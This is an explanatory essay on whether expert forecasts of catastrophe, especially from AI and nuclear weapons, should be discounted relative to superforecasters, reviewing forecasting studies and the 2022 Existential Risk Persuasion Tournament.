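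That reasoning can justify a high number. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam's chance of failure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%, and that each percentage point of underestimation does four times as much harm as each point of overestimation. The estimate with the lowest expected harm is 16%, because it leaves only a one-in-five chance of being too low. That is sensible as a safety margin, but as a forecast it is higher than the engineer's own average of 10%. Hinton, too, seems to have meant his 10% partly as a warning.

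### Money and reputation

Strategic optimism means exaggerating a project's prospects on purpose to win money or approval. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that forecasts for transport projects are often highly inaccurate and biased, as are those for other kinds of project. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues tested technical, psychological and political-economic explanations. Bad data alone should produce errors in both directions, so a consistent bias needs another cause. But an honest optimist and a promoter who exaggerates may publish the same forecast, which makes it hard to tell how much of the bias is deliberate.

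A company that exaggerates its prospects to attract investors also has reason to play down the dangers, though it might instead exaggerate a danger to make its product sound powerful. A researcher seeking funding to study that danger has reason to make it look large. For AI risk, these incentives could justify raising one specialist's estimate of disaster and lowering another's, but they don't show how much anyone has changed a forecast.

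Concern for reputation can make specialists more cautious. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people are less likely to let their wishes affect a forecast if they know someone will check it, because they don't want to be badly wrong. This should restrain forecasts about next year's products more than forecasts about the end of the century, which may not be tested in the forecaster's lifetime.

Caution could lead specialists to either underestimate or overestimate the risk of disaster. A scientist who fears that colleagues will laugh at them as an alarmist may give a low estimate, as Cotra's account of scientific norms would suggest, while a safety official who expects blame for failing to predict a disaster may give a high one. The experiments are only indirect evidence for either effect, since they did not study specialists protecting their reputations.

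### Details, obstacles and dates

Specialists' detailed knowledge of a case can distract them from how similar cases usually turn out. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, a guide to collecting expert judgements, lists this as a common source of bias. A detailed account of how a drug will work makes success seem likely, and a detailed account of how an AI system could escape control may make disaster seem likely too.

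*Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) offers some evidence that specialists are too hopeful about their own area. Cancer researchers were asked whether other laboratories would be able to reproduce published results. When a study fell within their particular expertise, they gave it at least a 75% chance of a statistically significant result in 63% of forecasts, compared with 51% for other studies. Their average Brier score was 0.61 for studies within their expertise and 0.52 for the others, both worse than answering 50% every time. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment also can't show whether the higher forecasts came from attention to detail or from a wish to see one's own area do well.

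Knowing a field in detail can also make experts miss developments. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, checked a forecasting exercise on medical devices after five years. The experts had expected some developments that never came and missed others that did. Apreda and colleagues think this was partly because the experts didn't reason systematically about the functions devices perform. Someone who thinks only about improving the current device can easily miss a different device that does the same job.

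Tichy attributes specialists' optimism to personal involvement and neglect of obstacles. Personal involvement would probably also make them play down dangers, though his surveys did not test that. Neglect of obstacles can lead them to exaggerate dangers. Some AI disasters would require firms or governments to give AI systems control of important equipment, and a forecaster who expects this too early will also expect the disaster too early.

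The chance that a technology causes a disaster by a given year is the chance that it is in use by then, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose a researcher gives AI a 60% chance of being powerful and widespread by 2040, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it is. The overall estimate is 6%. If enthusiasm for the field led the researcher to say 60% when the right figure was 30%, the corrected estimate is 3%. But if the same enthusiasm also led the researcher to say 10% when the right figure was 20%, the two errors cancel and the correct estimate is still 6%.

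Experts who are optimistic that a technology will succeed do not necessarily overestimate its dangers. Their optimism can lead them to expect the technology too early, and so to overestimate the chance of disaster by a certain year. This matters less for distant deadlines such as 2100, because a technology that arrives ten years late will still arrive well before then. Most of the causes of builders' optimism probably also lead them to underestimate how dangerous the technology will be once it exists. There is a stronger case for discounting risk specialists' estimates, because of who enters their field and what they spend their time thinking about.

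### What specialists may have learned

Risk specialists may have high estimates because they know more. If information about AI spreads outwards from the people closest to it, AGI researchers will change their minds first, then other AI researchers, then everyone else. Grace points out that this would produce the same order of predicted dates as selection.

Selection alone can't raise a group's average above the highest estimate anyone held before entering the field. Nobody in the invented population started above 20%, so if the specialists averaged 30%, some of them must have raised their estimates after they entered. Evidence might have persuaded them, but so might their colleagues' opinions.

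Selection also doesn't easily explain changes over time. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares three surveys of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The field's membership can't have changed enough in a year to account for most of the last shift, although different people may have answered. The wider field moved towards the early dates that AGI researchers had already been giving, so part of the gap that AI Impacts measured probably arose because AGI researchers had relevant information sooner. The wider field may instead have come to share their excitement, and the dates are still too far off to tell which explanation is right.

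In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2025) think AI researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses about its future, but caution that these researchers' expertise is in AI research.

To separate learning from selection, researchers could record people's estimates before they enter a field and again several years later. They would also have to follow the people who leave. Someone who concludes that a risk is small may well move on to other work, so the average estimate among those who stay could rise even if studying the risk had made most people less worried.

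## Experts against generalist forecasters on questions with known answers

The third premise of the argument for discounting specialists is that generalists with proven records are more accurate than specialists. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers are now known. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They were 99% confident that proven forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. But they found surprisingly few studies of whether proven forecasters beat experts, the only one of these claims that would justify replacing a specialist's forecast with a generalist's.

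### Tetlock's twenty-year study of experts

The best-known evidence against experts is Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over twenty years he collected forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialities. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) counts 82,361 probability estimates, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts some 28,000 predictions. These figures are consistent because the experts gave a probability for each of three possible outcomes per question, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500. Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

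The experts barely beat a "chimp" that gave each outcome an equal chance. Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past did better than the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better. But Collins points out that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that commentators rarely mention.

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his main finding was that experts were overconfident. Events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. Overconfident experts don't necessarily exaggerate change, since someone who is 90% sure that a government will survive can be overconfident too. He also said that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. If specialists share this habit, their forecasts of change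 need lowering for the next few years but may need raising for the distant future.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out questions experts would consider dumb. The results therefore show that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, but not about those on which their field agrees. Collins notes that the answer options also helped the "chimp", which guessed at random, because they excluded absurd forecasts such as growth of a million per cent. Tetlock thinks reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) deny that Tetlock's book showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps.

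A more basic limitation of Tetlock's book is that it can't show that proven generalists beat specialists, because nobody had identified a group of proven generalists at the time. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, reports that specialists were not significantly more reliable about their own region than non-specialists were. Leech rechecked the book and found that the "dilettantes" in its main comparison also had PhDs and were forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix. The comparison suggests that a narrow speciality adds little to what a highly educated professional already knows.

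Tetlock found that among the experts, "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. This difference could help a listener choose between specialists. A later Norwegian tournament only partly confirmed the finding. Participants' scores on general tests of fox-like thinking did not predict their accuracy, but those who took a hedgehog-like approach to the actual questions did worse.

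### Why a crowd usually beats an individual

Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts. When people err in opposite directions, averaging cancels much of the error. Comparing one group's combined forecast with another group's individual forecasts is therefore unfair.

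Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90%. Their mean forecast is 70%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.117 | 0.517 |
| Score of the mean forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The mean forecast beats the average person by 0.027 whether or not the event happens. This is the variance of the three forecasts, and the same relation holds for any group:

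average individual score = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts

A group's mean forecast can never score worse than its members' average score, and the more the members disagree, the larger its advantage. Suppose three generalists and three experts give the same forecasts, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. A researcher who combines the generalists' forecasts but scores the experts one at a time will find that the generalists had 23% less error.

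Averaging experts' forecasts can make them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how well 15 ways of motivating people would work in an experiment. The average forecast was more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If everyone on a panel joined their field because they expected too much of it, the panel's average will also be too high.

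### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project provided the first strong evidence about proven generalists, because it chose its superforecasters by their performance on one year's questions and tested them on the next year's. According to results collected by Kokotajlo, the project's forecasts beat those of IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Within the project, teams of ordinary forecasters beat the unorganised crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15–30%. If these margins compound, the superforecaster teams had roughly 40–50% less error than the crowd.

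In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 60 cents implies a 60% probability. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities directly and an organiser combines them.

The ordinary forecasters were also volunteers. Leech and Yagudin consider it almost trivial that forecasters beat the public, because people who enter these tournaments care more than most about current affairs and would do better through effort alone. But the superforecasters' lead over other volunteers needs a further explanation, and the Norwegian tournament suggests that much of this lead comes from individual ability. Norway's defence research institute, FFI (2022), collected 465,673 predictions from 1,375 people on 240 questions. Its best participants, who had no training and worked alone, were about as accurate as the trained American superforecasters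 working in teams when both forecast equally far ahead.

The 60 best Norwegian forecasters also beat defence researchers who had access to classified information. However, the organisers had picked the 60 for their scores on the same 150 questions, so some of them were probably just lucky. To check how much luck mattered, the organisers picked the 100 people who did best on the first 25 questions and scored them on the other 125. They stayed accurate, which suggests real skill, but this check doesn't show how much of the 60's lead over the researchers was luck.

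The best forecasters also seem to have overtaken simple models. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, a 2023 article for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Leech and Yagudin say that models still beat the few human forecasters tested by 2005, but that later studies found the best humans ahead. Models remain very good at extrapolating steady trends when they have plenty of clean data.

The superforecasters never competed against the experts in Tetlock's earlier research and probably had easier questions, so the superforecasters' success and the experts' failure don't show that generalists forecast better. FFI's *How to improve the accuracy of predictions in international politics?* points out that the experts struggled to beat guessing on questions three to five years ahead and were more accurate over shorter periods. The Good Judgment Project's questions had a horizon of about 100 days.

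### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. This became the most popular evidence that generalists beat experts.

People usually attribute the figure to an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues, which covers 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, note that fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column. They don't know what data he had seen.

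Goldstein and his colleagues did find a gap of about this size. The analysts' prediction market, run inside the intelligence community, had an average error score of 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, or 34.7% better. That method, called All Surveys Logit, combined the forecasts of superforecasters with those of a much larger number of ordinary volunteers. The project's researchers later described the result in print as a victory for superforecasters, but the study had no group made up only of superforecasters.

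All Surveys Logit was also much more elaborate than a simple average. It gave more weight to forecasters with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. Then it "extremized" the combined forecast by moving it closer to 0% or 100%. One way to do this is to square the odds, which turns a forecast of 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9). Extremizing can help when forecasters each know a different part of the evidence, because each is less sure than they would be if they knew all of it.

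The analysts' market had no such processing. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by researchers from the project, says that the best polls with the best algorithms were often at least as accurate as prediction markets. The volunteers' advantage could therefore have come partly from the algorithm. Goldstein's other comparisons support this. When volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. According to Leech and Yagudin's article for IFP, the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison was 10% and not statistically significant.

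Goldstein and his colleagues chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how about twenty methods had performed. Even if all the methods were equally good, one would have come out on top by luck. They replied that several others came within 2% of it, so luck in choosing the method probably explains little of the gap. Their scoring rule may also have affected the gap. They averaged each question's daily scores, which favors forecasters who give high probabilities to events that would close a question early. The volunteers in the polls were rewarded under this rule, but the traders in the two markets weren't.

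Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has directly comparable data on superforecasters and the analysts' market, and say that imprecise wording on Good Judgment's website added to the confusion. They instead make an indirect comparison. In the following year, the superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. If the two had also been equally accurate a year earlier, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by about a third.

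This is better evidence for the superforecasters than the original comparison, since it compares one market with another. But it combines results from different years, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that two methods are equally accurate. The superforecasters were also the best of thousands of people, whereas the analysts were not chosen for their forecasting records. The analysts may also have been forecasting outside their expertise. In a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review, Christian Ruhl points out that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

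A 35% better score is also a smaller improvement than it sounds. A forecaster would get it by saying 84% instead of 80% for an event that happens, or 8% instead of 10% for one that doesn't.

### How well analysts forecast in their reports

The market may be a poor guide to how well analysts forecast in their ordinary work. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that analysts often avoid numbers. The words they use instead, such as "likely", are hard to score.

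Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked five analysts to estimate the probabilities implied by traditional intelligence reports they had not worked on. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes this. The accuracy of the analysts' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the probabilities they drew from the reports, so the study may have measured the analysts' skill more than the reports' quality.

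Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports into numbers. The forecasts were very well calibrated on the whole but a little too cautious, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. The translation could introduce errors here too, but the results suggest that not all experts on world politics forecast as badly as the ones in Tetlock's book.

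### Disease outbreaks

A fair test would give a crowd of experts and a crowd of proven generalists the same questions and combine their answers in the same way. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared such crowds, an unpublished extension of a project on infectious disease. The published part, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021), had 562 volunteers forecast outbreaks of 19 diseases over 15 months. There were 61 questions with 217 possible answers, and the combined forecast was more accurate than any individual's.

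In the extension, experienced forecasters scored about 3% better than the experts. That is equivalent to giving an event that happens a probability of 80.3% instead of 80%. The most accurate people were experts who also had forecasting experience. All the experts had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, so they may have been better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, and Leech and Yagudin think the forecasters' advantage over typical experts could be larger.

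During the COVID-19 pandemic, users of the forecasting site Metaculus did better than a panel of experts at predicting how many cases and deaths the United States would have by certain dates. One anonymous user also gave one of the earliest warnings of the pandemic. That warning is weak evidence about generalists as a group because people picked it out afterwards, and Arrhenius is weak evidence about specialists for the same reason. The comparison on cases and deaths is more useful, but Leech and Yagudin warn that studies of this kind often don't control for each crowd's size or how often its members updated their forecasts. Updating matters in an epidemic because someone who updates a week later has seen another week of cases.

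The superforecaster Michael Story recalls that Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, found experts' explanations of what was going on more useful than forecasts. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, but a minister also needs to understand how a virus spreads and what might stop it.

### Social scientists and economists

In two large forecasting tournaments on social change, with results published in 2023, social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as historical averages, or than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. The comparison with the public is again between typical experts and a crowd, so it doesn't show that an ordinary person would have matched them. The scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and based their forecasts on earlier data.

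Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate, both about average outcomes and about how much each policy would change them. Paying people for accuracy or giving them a well-calibrated number to start from improved their predictions about as much as a university education did, but even the better non-experts were still much less accurate than the economists.

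Economists probably did well because they know how large such effects usually are, a base rate that most households lack. A superforecaster might look up the same information. Grewenig and colleagues did not test any superforecasters, so their study shows that experts can beat the public by a wide margin, but not whether they would beat proven generalists.

### Subjects on which specialists did better

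In one of the few long-run comparisons, specialists did better than other forecasters on a technical subject. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked people to forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked where borders would change. By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all the forecasts. On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

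The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied because it made their work look important. Specialists and generalists both overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less. On this subject, it made sense to lower the specialists' estimates, but replacing them with the generalists' higher ones would have increased the error.

The evidence is thin, though. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. The specialists' advantage would also have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2022. The generalists had no proven forecasting records, so superforecasters might have done better.

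Secret information can also give specialists an advantage over forecasters who rely on public sources. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021 and later very high. Metaculus users did not give an invasion more than a 50% chance until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, a few days before the battle of Kyiv, they gave Russian troops only a 15% chance of entering Kyiv. This is a single case, so it can't show which group usually forecasts better.

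### How much weight a proven generalist deserves

Superforecasters clearly outperform the public, but the evidence that they beat experts is much weaker. In reasonably fair comparisons, their measured advantage over experts ranges from about 3% to 10%, and the 10% difference could be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports overall parity between the two groups on the tournament's first 38 resolved questions. Leech and Yagudin still suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts who have no training in giving probabilities.

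Their best practical argument for using generalists, which doesn't depend on that figure, is that a forecaster's scores are public, whereas an expert's reputation usually rests on publications and posts that don't measure forecasting. Even if the best expert on a subject would beat the best generalist, a listener may be unable to tell which expert that is, and must choose between a generalist with an excellent record and an expert who may be average.

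Warren Hatch of Good Judgment responded to the review by arguing for using superforecasters and experts together. The disease results support him, since people who were both superforecasters and experts did best. When a specialist and a proven generalist disagree, a forecast between the two is therefore more reasonable than one that ignores the specialist. Leech and Yagudin suspected, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, which few of these contests covered.

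## The 2022 tournament on catastrophe and extinction

The contests between experts and generalists mostly concerned elections, wars, epidemics and other events whose outcomes would be known within a year or two. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked both groups about disasters that might kill much or all of humanity by 2100. Nobody can score those answers yet, but they show how far the two groups disagree, whether experts consider their own field more dangerous than other experts do, and whether months of argument bring people's forecasts closer together.

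Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed Karger, an economist and FRI's research director. He and Tetlock planned the tournament in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his estimates of existential risks in his book *The Precipice*, and many people were citing them, but Karger and Tetlock could not find a systematic survey of what experts in different fields thought.

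### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Some pages, such as *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the nuclear questions, so 89 must be the number of superforecasters.

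FRI spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans (about 800 million people in 2022) within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans left alive. Every participant gave probabilities of both for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI spending.

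Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI combined these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words by Karger's estimate.

FRI paid cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful. For questions that nobody can score for decades, it used reciprocal scoring, a method proposed by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) that rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

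The experts and superforecasters did not converge in their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind the tournament's design, which was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would bring the two groups to agree on good forecasts.

### The probabilities for 2100

The table gives the median final forecasts. The first row covers all the experts, the second only the AI experts and the third only the nuclear experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* contains the totals for any cause.

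| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons was about seven times the superforecasters'. Measured by these ratios, experts and superforecasters disagreed almost as much about nuclear weapons as about AI. However, the gap was 2.6 percentage points for AI and less than 0.5 for nuclear weapons. The ratio matters for a cost-benefit calculation, because eight times the probability means eight times the expected harm, while the gap in points matters more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as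 1%.

If extinction would almost always begin with a catastrophe, dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. For AI, this chance is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the two groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and much less about how one would end. For nuclear weapons, it is about 7% for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters, so they disagreed more about how a catastrophe would end. FRI suggests that this was because they had different views of nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight.

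The superforecasters gave biological catastrophes a 1.8% chance by 2100, including 0.8% for engineered pathogens. They gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, about a seventh of their figure for nuclear weapons. Ord had ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war, at about 3% and 0.1% over the next century, though he was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes some disasters that people survive.

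The groups agreed about extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004%. Karger had thought that experts might give higher numbers for everything, and he takes this agreement as evidence that they don't. It isn't conclusive, because for asteroids, unlike for AI, forecasters can look up a rate that scientists have estimated from past impacts, and anyone who does will give a similar answer.

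### Did experts think their own field more dangerous?

If specialists exaggerate the dangers they study, nuclear experts should give higher probabilities of nuclear disaster than other experts do. Comparing them only with superforecasters would be a poor test, because the two groups differ in much more than their knowledge of nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute gives separate medians for 2100 that allow a better one:

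| Group | People | Nuclear catastrophe | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts in other fields | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| Public | 478 | 10% | 2% |

The nuclear experts showed no sign of exaggerating the risk of catastrophe. Their median forecast for 2100 was the same as that of experts in other fields, and their median for 2030 was lower, at 1% compared with 1.4%. This fits Tetlock's much longer study of nuclear proliferation, in which the specialists overestimated the danger less than other people did.

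The nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction was nearly three times that of experts in other fields. They may have exaggerated the risk or known more about nuclear winter. Some participants distrusted the research on nuclear winter because many of the people who produce it have campaigned for arms control. But as one team pointed out, it's hard to tell whether the campaigning led to the frightening models or the reverse. The nuclear experts' median also comes from only 13 answers, so a few different recruits could have changed it a lot.

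Little of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from experts judging their own field. Experts who did not specialise in nuclear weapons still gave probabilities twice as high as the superforecasters' for nuclear catastrophe and 2.6 times as high for nuclear extinction. Nuclear experts might well have given higher figures than the superforecasters even if they had no tendency to exaggerate. The same could be true of the AI experts, so their 3% does not by itself show that working on AI made them overestimate its dangers.

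### A general outlook on danger

FRI found that participants who gave high probabilities for AI disasters also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear disasters. This suggests that many participants' forecasts reflected a general outlook on risk. For example, someone who thinks governments usually contain new dangers will worry less about pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI than someone who thinks governments usually fail to.

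A correlation like this could also come from how people use numbers. One person may write 1% for anything very unlikely, while another writes 0.001%, and the first will look more worried about everything. Or the risks may really be connected. A war between great powers, for example, could make nuclear attacks more likely and lead governments to rush AI development, so a person who expects such a war should give higher probabilities for both.

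If outlook explains much of the disagreement, the AI experts' high figures would come less from excitement about AI, the usual reason given for discounting them, than from a belief that the world is fragile. People who believe this are probably more likely to study catastrophes, so selection could still have raised the experts' median. The superforecasters' outlook is no more neutral. They earned their title on questions about a fairly stable period, when expecting little change often made forecasts more accurate.

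The superforecasters were gloomier than the experts on at least one question. They expected more nuclear warheads in 2030, although very few nuclear experts answered that question.

### What the two groups expected from AI

The groups disagreed less about AI's future capabilities than about their consequences. FRI asked when an AI system would have a long list of advanced capabilities, and the median answer was 2046 among the experts and 2060 among the superforecasters. The experts expected an AI system to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

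The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed much more about the economy. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%. The experts' probability was around ten times as high, even though the question was not about disaster. An economy growing 15% a year doubles about every five years.

In their written arguments, people who worried more about AI expected faster progress and thought it would be harder to make AI systems act on human values. They also expected companies and governments to keep using more powerful systems despite the danger. People who worried less thought that progress would slow, or that regulation and caution would keep dangerous systems out of use. Much of this disagreement is about how institutions behave, which AI experts have no obvious advantage in predicting, although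 whether regulators act in time also depends on how quickly the technology advances.

### Who took part

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's full report, as quoted by a commenter on its announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider extinction from AI one of the most important problems. Tetlock's team recruited partly through a post on the movement's online forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*.

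This probably raised the experts' median for AI, but the percentages don't show by how much. People may attend meetups because they already worry about AI, or they may start worrying after they attend. The movement's influence also doesn't easily explain the nuclear figures. Ord is one of its best-known philosophers, and his estimate of 0.1% for nuclear war was well below the nuclear experts' 0.55%, even though his definition covered more outcomes.

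Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspects that experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to high estimates. This would apply less to superforecasters, who already thought of themselves as people who enter tournaments.

Karger describes selection in the other direction, which would have made the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Some of the most worried experts may have refused to spend fifty hours forecasting because they wanted to work on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

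### Large differences within each group

Forecasters within each group disagreed more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest probability was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' answers to the same question lay between one in a thousand and near certainty.

When answers differ this much, the method of combining them matters. Suppose five people answer 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%. Their median is 0.4%, but their average is 4.7%, almost all of which comes from the two highest answers. FRI reports medians, which would stay the same even if those two answers were much higher. But the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is only the middle of a very wide range, and many of them gave answers far from it.

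For the superforecasters' total extinction risk, the top of the 95% interval around the median was only about twice the bottom. Another group of similar superforecasters would therefore probably have had a similar median, but the narrow interval doesn't show that the true risk is likely to lie inside it.

### Percentages and odds

The strongest reason to doubt the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts is that members of the public gave similar ones. When FRI surveyed people recruited online, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

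FRI then asked the public again, this time for odds such as "1 in 1,000", and showed them eight to ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop without any new information about AI.

The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When FRI removed the least likely examples in later work, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was extremely unlikely, and chosen whichever number seemed to express that. The experiment also changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which had more effect.

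Knowing the probability of a similar event can improve a forecast. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger asks Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guesses less than one in a million. He tells her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and she changes her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. Because researchers can check answers like these, they can learn which ways of asking produce better estimates of rare events. It is less clear whether the same methods would improve estimates of extinction.

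FRI has not repeated the experiment with the tournament's participants. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even if a change of format reduced the AI experts' 3% only a hundredfold, the result would be 0.03%, far below the superforecasters' current median. The briefing material for the AI question may also have influenced the answers, since it listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

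### Nuclear war without a clear base rate

The participants could not agree on a base rate for nuclear war, even though the world has had nuclear weapons for almost eighty years. Most said it was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years, depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. Some excluded even those bombings because they considered the Second World War exceptional.

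Some of those who started from zero used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, its yearly probability is unlikely to be above 3/*n*. For 77 years, this gives 3.9% a year. At that rate, a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95% likely. The rule gives only an upper limit, and almost any forecast falls below this one.

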